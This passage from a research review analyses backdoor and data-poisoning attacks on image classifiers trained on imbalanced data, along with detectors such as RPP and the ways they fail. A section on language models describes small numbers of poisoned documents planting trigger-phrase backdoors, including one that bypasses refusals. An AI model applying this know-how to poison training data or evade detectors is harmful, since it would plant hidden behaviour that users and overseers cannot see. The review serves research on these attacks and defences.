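Attacks succeeded less often when they targeted the two smaller classes than the two larger ones, but success didn't fall steadily with class size. Attacks targeting the smallest class succeeded about ten times as often as those targeting the class with 300 images, although the smallest class had half as many poisoned images. There was only one class of each size, so differences between the signs could easily explain this. For example, the network might be less likely to learn a trigger if it already recognises a sign very reliably from its shape or colours.

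A second experiment in *Wicked Oddities* varied the number of poisoned images while keeping the target the same. In the largest sign class, raising the number from 75 to 300 increased the success rate only from 47.6% to 48.7%. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 250 to 1,000 increased the success rate from 50.3% to 78.5%. If the number of images explains the failures on small sign classes, it must matter mainly below about 75 images.

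Even on the largest sign class, a small patch trigger with 300 randomly chosen images succeeded on only about 6% of test images. How hard a class is to target can therefore depend on the trigger.

The paper proposes poisoning outliers instead of random images, and uses a pretrained network to find them. This raised the success rate for all four sign classes without using more images. For the class of 300, the rate rose from almost nothing to 24.4%. The random images had apparently been too easy to recognise without the trigger. Even with outliers, the success rate for the smallest class was only half that for the largest, so better selection didn't make up for the difference in size or any other differences between the classes.

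A rare class gives an attacker fewer unusual images to choose from, but in a test on CIFAR-10, a smaller choice lowered the attack's success rate by only 7.5 percentage points. Poisoning 250 outliers succeeded 68.9% of the time when the attacker could see only 1,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class, compared with 76.4% when all 5,000 were available. With random selection, the rates were 45.3% and 50.3%.

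### Augmentation and trigger strength

Pang and colleagues' remedy for the attacker, D2AO, augments clean and triggered images differently. Clean images get class-specific augmentation, much as in CUDA, while triggered images get milder changes that the trigger generator learns to handle. This is meant to keep strong augmentation from distorting the triggers, and they cite earlier work in which strong augmentation neutralised backdoors.

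Their own tests give only weak support for this. They varied the strength of the augmentation for triggered images and measured success for two target classes:

| Augmentation strength | Success, largest class | Success, medium class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 97.6% |

For the largest class, the attack's success rose and then fell as the augmentation got stronger, as expected. For the medium class, the strongest augmentation gave the best result. D2AO adds the trigger after the augmentation, so the augmentation changes the image but not the trigger. A defender's augmentation could distort the trigger too, which could weaken the attack more. Even so, WaNet and the input-aware attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against networks trained with CUDA, where the triggered images got the augmentation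 meant for their original class.

D2AO's advantage over these attacks is also small. Its average success rate was 97.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9% for WaNet, and 98.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.0% for the input-aware attack. The older dirty-label attacks had already succeeded on rare classes in both datasets, so D2AO's success there is not evidence that augmentation had been protecting those classes.

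The strength of the trigger mattered much more. When the trigger made up 10% of the blended image, D2AO succeeded about 98% of the time for the largest class and 97% for the medium one. At 5%, the figures were 79% and 82%, and at 1% they were 39% and 19%. The gap at the lowest strength could mean that class size matters more when triggers are weak, as in the invented two-class model. But this compares only two classes, and Pang and colleagues didn't repeat it with a rare one.

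### Defences on the long-tailed networks

Pang and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Two of them, MNTD and K-ARM, try to detect whether a network has a backdoor. On ten networks with a backdoor, one for each target class, and ten clean ones, their accuracy ranged from 35% to 56%, about as good as guessing.

A third detector, Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that the network can be made to predict by adding an unusually small pattern to the input. It flagged most of the older attacks but not D2AO. CUDA raised the detector's warning score even for a clean network, so part of the signal came from the rebalanced training. The attacks in this test targeted the largest class, so the test does not show whether the detector would work for a rare one.

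The other two defences remove parts of the network. Fine-pruning, which removes parts that are seldom active on clean images, didn't weaken D2AO. CLP removes parts that it considers too sensitive to changes in the input, with very different results for the five attacks:

| Attack | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 85.4% → 15.8% | 78.9% → 73.6% |
| WaNet | 93.0% → 67.6% | 74.6% → 53.6% |
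| Input-aware | 92.0% → 80.5% | 76.0% → 57.1% |
| D2AO | 98.2% → 96.4% | 76.7% → 73.9% |
| Sinusoidal | 93.2% → 94.0% | 75.4% → 67.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that networks trained on long-tailed data don't meet the conditions CLP relies on. They didn't test CLP on networks trained on balanced data for comparison, so the type of attack could be just as important.

### Backdoors that can reach every class

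The attacks described so far each target one class. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) built a backdoor that lets an attacker choose any target class when using the model. Each class has its own trigger, and classes that look similar to a pretrained network have similar triggers. With 2,000 relabelled images, two for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average success rate was 80.1%. With unrelated random triggers, it was 0.1%.

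They also tested how much poisoning other classes helps an attack on a given class. They poisoned only one image in each of 100 classes and increased the number in each of the remaining 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. With random triggers, poisoning the other classes didn't help.

This complicates the counting explanation, because the model learned the parts of a trigger from images with other labels. An attacker might be able to backdoor a rare class in the same way, by relabelling one image as the rare class and many more as common classes. But Schneider and colleagues didn't test this on rare classes. The 1,000 ImageNet classes are almost equal in size, so the 100 classes had few poisoned images but about as many clean images as the other classes.

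Their larger experiments used the 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 largest classes of ImageNet-21K, which removes most of the imbalance. Based on the totals they report, the 2,000 largest classes average about 1,510 images per class, the next 2,000 about 1,240, and the 2,000 after those about 1,150. With 12,000 poisoned images in each experiment, the average attack success rate was 99.7% for 2,000 classes, 91.8% for 4,000 and 47.3% for 6,000. The drop probably has little to do with rarity, since the attacker had six poisoned images per class with 2,000 classes but only two with 6,000.

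Schneider and colleagues report only the average over all target classes, which could hide a failure on the smaller ones. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a newer universal backdoor to be invisible. It reached an average success rate of up to 91.3% on ImageNet with 0.16% of the images poisoned. This experiment also used about 1,300 images in every class, so neither experiment shows whether a universal backdoor reaches rare classes as easily as common ones. Repeating the test with one poisoned image per class on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, and reporting success for each class, would help answer this.

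## Backdoors that turn rare classes into a common one, and their detection

Unlike Pang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues mostly study backdoors that push images from rare classes into a common one. They conclude that class imbalance makes this attack easier and the poisoned examples harder to find. Both conclusions call for some caution, because they created the imbalance in a way that also made the datasets much smaller.

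### Poisoning nine rare classes

The main experiment uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues kept every image of one digit and removed images of the other nine until the imbalance ratio was 2, 10, 100 or 200. They then added a trigger pattern to a few random images of the nine rare digits, relabelled these as the common digit, and trained a small network on the altered data.

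In one version, they poisoned 18 images whatever the ratio. The success rate rose with the ratio and passed 95% under extreme imbalance. A long-tailed version with 45 poisoned images showed the same trend. However, 18 images are a much larger share of a small dataset than of a large one. With about 6,000 images per digit, the numbers are roughly:

| | Balanced | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in total | 60,000 | 6,270 |
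| Images of the nine other digits | 54,000 | 270 |
| Share poisoned, if 18 images are poisoned | 0.03% | 0.29% |
| Images poisoned, if the share is 0.3% | 180 | 19 |

Lin and colleagues therefore also kept the share fixed at 0.3%, and success still rose with the ratio. They varied the trigger's size, measured by its Euclidean norm. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a trigger of size 4 could turn 16 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white.

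The table gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the corrected gain after a comma. The baseline for the corrected gain is the weakest trigger's success rate at the same ratio. Lin and colleagues report no baseline.

| Trigger size | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 33.7, 0.23 | 30.5, 0.18 | 39.6, 0.22 | 49.2, 0.21 |
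| 3 | 35.6, 0.25 | 38.3, 0.27 | 52.1, 0.38 | 68.0, 0.50 |
| 4 | 39.2, 0.29 | 49.4, 0.40 | 100, 1.00 | 99.5, 0.99 |
| 6 | 52.3, 0.44 | 84.8, 0.82 | 100, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 |
| 8 | 90.5, 0.89 | 99.8, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 | 100, 1.00 |

For a trigger of size 2, the correction removes the whole effect of imbalance. The raw success rate rises from 33.7% to 49.2%, but the gain stays at about 0.2. For a trigger of size 4, the effect is real, because ordinary mistakes couldn't account for a success rate of 99.5% even if they made up all of the weakest trigger's 36%. With the strongest triggers, imbalance can add little because the attack already works on balanced data. The same is true of CIFAR-10, where an attack with the same share of poisoned images succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at every imbalance ratio from 1 to 200.

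### Mistakes without a trigger

A network trained mostly on one class tends to put rare inputs into that class even without a trigger, and the attacker's success rate includes these mistakes. Suppose that, in the two-class model invented earlier, a weak trigger moves rare inputs by 1 towards the common class. With equal classes, the trigger succeeds 16% of the time, but the model misclassifies 2% of rare inputs without it. With a ratio of 200, these figures are 63% and 25%. The raw success rates therefore exaggerate how much more effective the trigger becomes. The corrected gain, which counts only rare inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, still rises from 0.14 to 0.50, because imbalance moves the boundary closer to the rare inputs and the same trigger pushes more of them across.

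On CIFAR-10, ordinary mistakes could be a larger part of the attack's reported success. At a ratio of 200, Lin and colleagues checked a network after 20 passes through the training data and found an attack success rate of 84.6% and an AUC of 0.585 for the rare classes. AUC measures how well a network's scores separate classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The network could barely recognise the rare classes, and 96% of its training images belonged to the common class, so it would probably have classified many rare images as the common class even without a trigger.

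Score adjustment is a better test because it removes much of this bias. When Lin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with Menon and colleagues' adjustment, the success rate at a ratio of 200 fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%. The trigger itself must therefore account for most of the attack's success in the adjusted network. The small drop is in the direction expected from removing the head start, since the adjustment lowers the common class's score by 5.3 points at this ratio.

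Lin and colleagues don't control for the size of the training set either. At a ratio of 200, the MNIST training set had about a tenth as many images as the balanced one, and the network trained for about a tenth as many steps. A balanced set of 6,270 images, 19 of them poisoned, would have been a fairer comparison.

Their results do contain a partial control, though. Raising the ratio from 100 to 200 cuts each rare digit from 60 images to 30 but shrinks the whole dataset by only 4%, from 6,540 images to 6,270. The gain for a trigger of size 3 still rises from 0.38 to 0.50. The total number of images can't explain that rise, but the shortage of rare images might.

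In one additional test, Lin and colleagues aimed the backdoor at a rare class of CIFAR-10 instead. They report that the success rate stayed above 90%, again with 0.3% of the data poisoned. At an imbalance ratio of 200, that is between 16 and 34 poisoned images, depending on the shape of the imbalance, in a class with 25 real ones. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding that dirty-label attacks reach rare classes easily.

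### Count and share in language models

Work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models of every size, but with 100 it didn't. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

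Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. They found the same in a test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in that model.

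If image classifiers behaved the same way, removing clean images would make little difference to an attack with 18 poisoned images. An attack that poisons a fixed share of the images would get weaker as the imbalance ratio rose, because the number of poisoned images would fall from 180 to 19. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, both attacks succeeded more often as the ratio rose. Neither the count nor the overall share of poisoned images explains these results, so the class imbalance itself probably contributes.

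But the language-model experiments didn't vary the balance between classes, or the share of triggered examples among the inputs that the backdoor was meant to affect. In one of them, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of unrelated harmless data, but always included one untriggered harmful request for each triggered one.

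When 0.3% of the MNIST training images are poisoned, the balanced set has one poisoned image for every 300 images of the nine source digits. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it has one for every 14. The network then sees far fewer clean, correctly labelled examples of the rare digits, which may be why the trigger succeeds so easily. An experiment could test this by varying the number of clean images in the source classes while keeping the target class, the total size and the number of poisoned images fixed.

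### Why detectors weaken on uneven data

A defender who suspects poisoning can search the training data for tampered examples and remove them before training the final model. Lin and colleagues compared their own detector with twelve others on ten attacks. Many of the older detectors look for a pattern across a whole class or dataset, and class imbalance distorts these patterns in several ways.

Activation clustering groups the examples in each class by their features and treats an unusual group as poisoned. At an imbalance ratio of 100 on CIFAR-10, a share of 0.3% would mean 16 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones in the common class. Clustering methods tend to form groups of similar size, so they rarely isolate so few images.

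Confusion training disrupts what a model learns from ordinary features and then looks for examples the model still classifies correctly, since these may contain a trigger. But with the same imbalance, a model that ignores its input and always predicts the common class classifies about 92% of the images correctly, so clean images from that class look as suspicious as the poisoned ones.

Other detectors alter an input and flag it if the prediction hardly changes. SCALE-UP increases the pixel values, while STRIP perturbs the input and measures how uncertain the predictions are. A network biased towards one class also gives consistent predictions for clean images, so these detectors can flag these too. On MNIST, the share of clean images that SCALE-UP flagged rose from 17.5% at an imbalance ratio of 2 to 84.3% at a ratio of 100.

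TED and IBD-PSC were the strongest of the older methods on imbalanced data. TED follows an input's features through the network's layers, and IBD-PSC checks whether predictions stay the same when the network's parameters change. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with false alarm rates in brackets. The averages over the ten attacks are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Detector | BadNets, ratio 2 | BadNets, ratio 100 | Average, ratio 2 | Average, ratio 100 |
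|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 56.1 (16.1) | 39.2 (0.4) | 37 (18) | 15 (2) |
| Confusion training | 75.1 (12.6) | 0.0 (14.0) | 75 (13) | 4 (6) |
| STRIP | 90.2 (18.9) | 49.5 (22.4) | 51 (20) | 24 (21) |
| SCALE-UP | 95.8 (44.0) | 90.7 (45.3) | 74 (33) | 53 (29) |
| TED | 96.2 (4.8) | 76.9 (9.3) | 88 (12) | 60 (19) |
| IBD-PSC | 95.3 (6.8) | 85.4 (12.0) | 87 (13) | 63 (19) |
| RPP | 96.7 (3.2) | 100.0 (9.2) | 91 (11) | 71 (13) |

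Part of the decline may come from having fewer poisoned images. At a share of 0.3%, there would be about 83 poisoned images at an imbalance ratio of 2 but only 16 at a ratio of 100. Lin and colleagues attribute several failures to the small number of poisoned examples, noting, for instance, that one detector often isolated only two or three. Testing a balanced set with 16 poisoned images would show how much of the decline comes from imbalance.

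Another of the twelve methods, much like Neural Cleanse, looks for a class that small changes to an image can reach unusually easily. On BadNets, its detection rate fell from 73.9% to 13.6%. Lin and colleagues say its estimates become unstable when classes have few images. The bias towards the common class may also cause errors, since that class would be easy to reach even without a backdoor.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee also weakened. One, DPA, splits the training data into 50 parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A prediction is certified if a given number of changed labels couldn't have altered it. The share of test images with correct, certified predictions fell from 56.2% on balanced CIFAR-10 to 14.8% at an imbalance ratio of 200. At that ratio, each rare class has 25 images, so at least half of the 50 models train on no images of a given rare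 class. For comparison, a model that always predicted the common class would be right on 10% of the balanced test set.

### Measuring stability under noise

Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) tests each example separately. Its main assumption is that a backdoor trigger is a very strong signal, so adding a little random noise to an image that contains the trigger should barely change the network's output. The same noise should change the output more for a clean image.

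The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, so that the network learns any backdoor in them. The defender then adds random noise to an example several times and measures how far the network's probabilities move:

score(x) = (1/J) · Σ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

Here J is the number of noisy copies (usually three), εⱼ is the noise in copy j, and pₖ is the probability of class k. For each copy, the formula takes the largest change in any class's probability, then averages these changes over the copies. A low score means the prediction is stable, which makes the example suspicious.

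Suppose the network gives a triggered image a 99% probability of belonging to the target class, and the three noisy copies get 98%, 99% and 96%. If no other class changes by more, the score is (0.01 + 0 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.013. A clean photograph of a cat gets 90% for "cat" without noise and 55%, 30% and 75% with it. Its score is (0.35 + 0.60 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.37.

The defender needs a small set of images known to be clean to decide how low a score must be for RPP to flag an image. RPP sets this threshold by ranking the clean images' scores, a method called conformal calibration. With n clean images and an error setting α, the threshold is the score at position α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up. For 100 images and an α of 5%, that is the sixth-lowest score. If that score is 0.08, RPP flags the triggered image and passes the cat.

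The ranking also limits the false alarm rate. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the 100 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls at or below the threshold is 6/101, or 5.9%. Lin and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of α + 1/(n + 1), or 6.0%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, which makes the method attractive for uneven data. The defender also needs only the network's output probabilities.

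Lin and colleagues call the detector certified because they state a condition under which it must catch a poisoned example. Roughly, the trigger must be large enough compared with the noise. However, the theorem assumes a limit on how much noise changes the network's response to the triggered image, and in practice they use the detection threshold as that limit. A large trigger that stopped working when the defender added noise would break this assumption, so the guarantee covers only triggers that survive noise.

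### Where the detector does better

RPP had the highest average detection rate at both imbalance ratios in the comparison, leading the next-best method by 3 percentage points at a ratio of 2 and by 9 points at a ratio of 100. At a ratio of 200, it found 59% of the poisoned examples on average, compared with 43% for IBD-PSC, but this was down from 95% on balanced data. Judging examples one by one helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of imbalance.

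Lin and colleagues report a threshold of about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. The biased network hardly changes its predictions for clean images when noise is added, so stable predictions are a weaker sign of poisoning. Calibration lowers the threshold but can't separate clean and poisoned images whose scores overlap.

The results also depend on the attack. At a ratio of 100, RPP found every example poisoned by BadNets but only 52.2% of those poisoned by ISSBA, which makes a different faint trigger for each image. SCALE-UP found 63.7% of the ISSBA examples but flagged 32.9% of clean images, three times as many as RPP. TED found 60.7% and flagged 20.1% of clean images. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with naturally uneven classes, RPP found between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. Lin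 and colleagues report that RPP still often detects poisoned examples when attackers adapt to the defence, but they didn't test attackers who could tamper with the calibration images.

It also worked when the target class was rare. On CIFAR-10, it found between 90.0% and 99.9% of the examples that BadNets had relabelled as a rare class, with false alarm rates between 2.9% and 10.1%. With score adjustment during training, it found between 83.0% and 99.2%, but the false alarm rate reached 26.1%.

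When so few examples are poisoned, even a modest false alarm rate means that most flagged examples are clean. In the CIFAR-10 set at a ratio of 100, 16 of the 5,450 images are poisoned. RPP catches all 16 when the attack is BadNets, but it also flags 9.2% of the clean images, or about 500, so only 3% of the flagged images are poisoned. If many of the other 97% came from rare classes, removing them would make the imbalance worse. Lin and colleagues warn that false alarms may fall unevenly across classes, but they don't report the rate for each class.

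### More false alarms than the theorem allows

The reported false alarm rates exceed the 6% bound. With 100 calibration images and an error setting of 5%, the rates against BadNets reached 23.9% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet. An unlucky choice of calibration images can't explain this, since only one calibration set in twenty should give a rate above about 10%.

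Lin and colleagues don't directly explain the gap, although they mention unrepresentative calibration images as a limitation. Their main experiments used a balanced calibration set, but the data they inspected were imbalanced. The theorem requires both sets to come from the same distribution.

The mismatch could easily produce this many false alarms. At a ratio of 100, 92% of the training images belong to the common class, but only 10 of the 100 calibration images do. Suppose the network's confidence in the common class is so high that these ten images have the ten lowest scores. The sixth-lowest score then lies near the middle of the range for common images, so RPP would flag about 6/11 of the common class, or about half of all clean images. In practice the classes' scores overlap more, so the rate would probably fall between 6% and 50%.

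Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used calibration images with the same skew as the training data, the highest false alarm rate fell from 31.2% to 4.7% on TinyImageNet and from 29.6% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10. The lowest detection rate on TinyImageNet also fell, from 99.3% to 85.7%, as one would expect from a lower threshold. They nevertheless conclude that balancing the calibration set makes no difference to detection.

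A rate of 12.4% is still twice the bound, and mismatched classes can't explain high rates on balanced data, such as the 18.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images that RPP flagged with a DenseNet161 network. The preliminary network has trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. It may have partly memorised the inspected images, which would make its predictions for them more stable and their scores lower, so the two groups would differ even if their classes matched perfectly.

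Lin and colleagues did test the bound, but their test avoids this problem because the network had not trained on any of the images used. They set aside 1,000 clean images, calibrated on some and measured false alarms on the rest. Over 300 repetitions with 100 calibration images, they report rates between 4.0% and 5.5%. They describe these as 95th percentiles, but chance alone should put that percentile near 10%, so the figures look more like averages. The test confirms that the ranking argument works when its conditions hold. A defender could restore those conditions by training the preliminary network on half of the suspect data, inspecting the other half, and then swapping the halves. The calibration images would also need the right class mix.

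### Using a backdoor defence to correct imbalance

Backdoors and class imbalance can both make a network far too confident in one class. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) uses this similarity to adapt a backdoor defence to correct for imbalance. Lin and colleagues cite what appears to be a later version, published in 2025, to support their view that imbalance makes defences less reliable.

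Wang and colleagues' defence caps the outputs of units inside a trained network without changing its weights. Most image networks have units whose output can grow without limit, so a trigger can produce a signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image. To choose the caps, they alternate between searching for inputs that give each class the largest possible lead over the others and lowering the caps to reduce those leads.

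Against backdoors, they also require the clipped network to keep its original class scores on a few clean images, since a backdoor hardly affects clean images. On balanced CIFAR-10, with 50 images available to the defender, the defence cut the success rate of the WaNet backdoor from 96.3% to 4.2%. For a backdoor triggered by a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, the rate fell from 99.3% to 26.2%.

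With imbalance, the scores on clean images are the problem, so preserving them is a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced this requirement with one that rewards correct labels on a small balanced set, with 50 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 5 per class for CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images in per cent:

| Training data | Original network | Backdoor version | Imbalance version |
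|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed, ratio 100 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, step, ratio 100 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed, ratio 100 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, step, ratio 100 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 37.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted version improved accuracy considerably on rare classes but lowered it moderately on common ones. It failed on the step version of CIFAR-100, where each rare class had only five training images. The original network recognised almost none of the test images from most of these classes, and capping existing signals can't add features that the network never learned.

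The idea borrowed from backdoor defence contributes less than these results suggest. Without the part that limits the largest leads, Wang and colleagues' method still reached 80.1% accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10, compared with 80.8% for the best setting that included it. Most of the improvement must have come from adjusting the network on 500 balanced images. Limiting the leads did shift some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest.

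Correcting the imbalance during training worked slightly better. A method that adjusts the class scores reached 82.5% on long-tailed CIFAR-10, and adding the ceilings afterwards lowered this to 82.0%. The ceilings are therefore mainly useful to someone who has received a finished network and can't retrain it.

Such a person may not know whether the network has a backdoor, a bias from uneven data, or both. Wang and colleagues tested the two problems separately and suggest that a defender could apply both corrections side by side. The attack from rare classes to a common one would be an especially hard test, because the backdoor and the imbalance both bias the network toward the same class. A detector that looks for one class with an unusually large lead could flag a network that has no backdoor, and a defender who attributed the lead to imbalance could miss a real backdoor.
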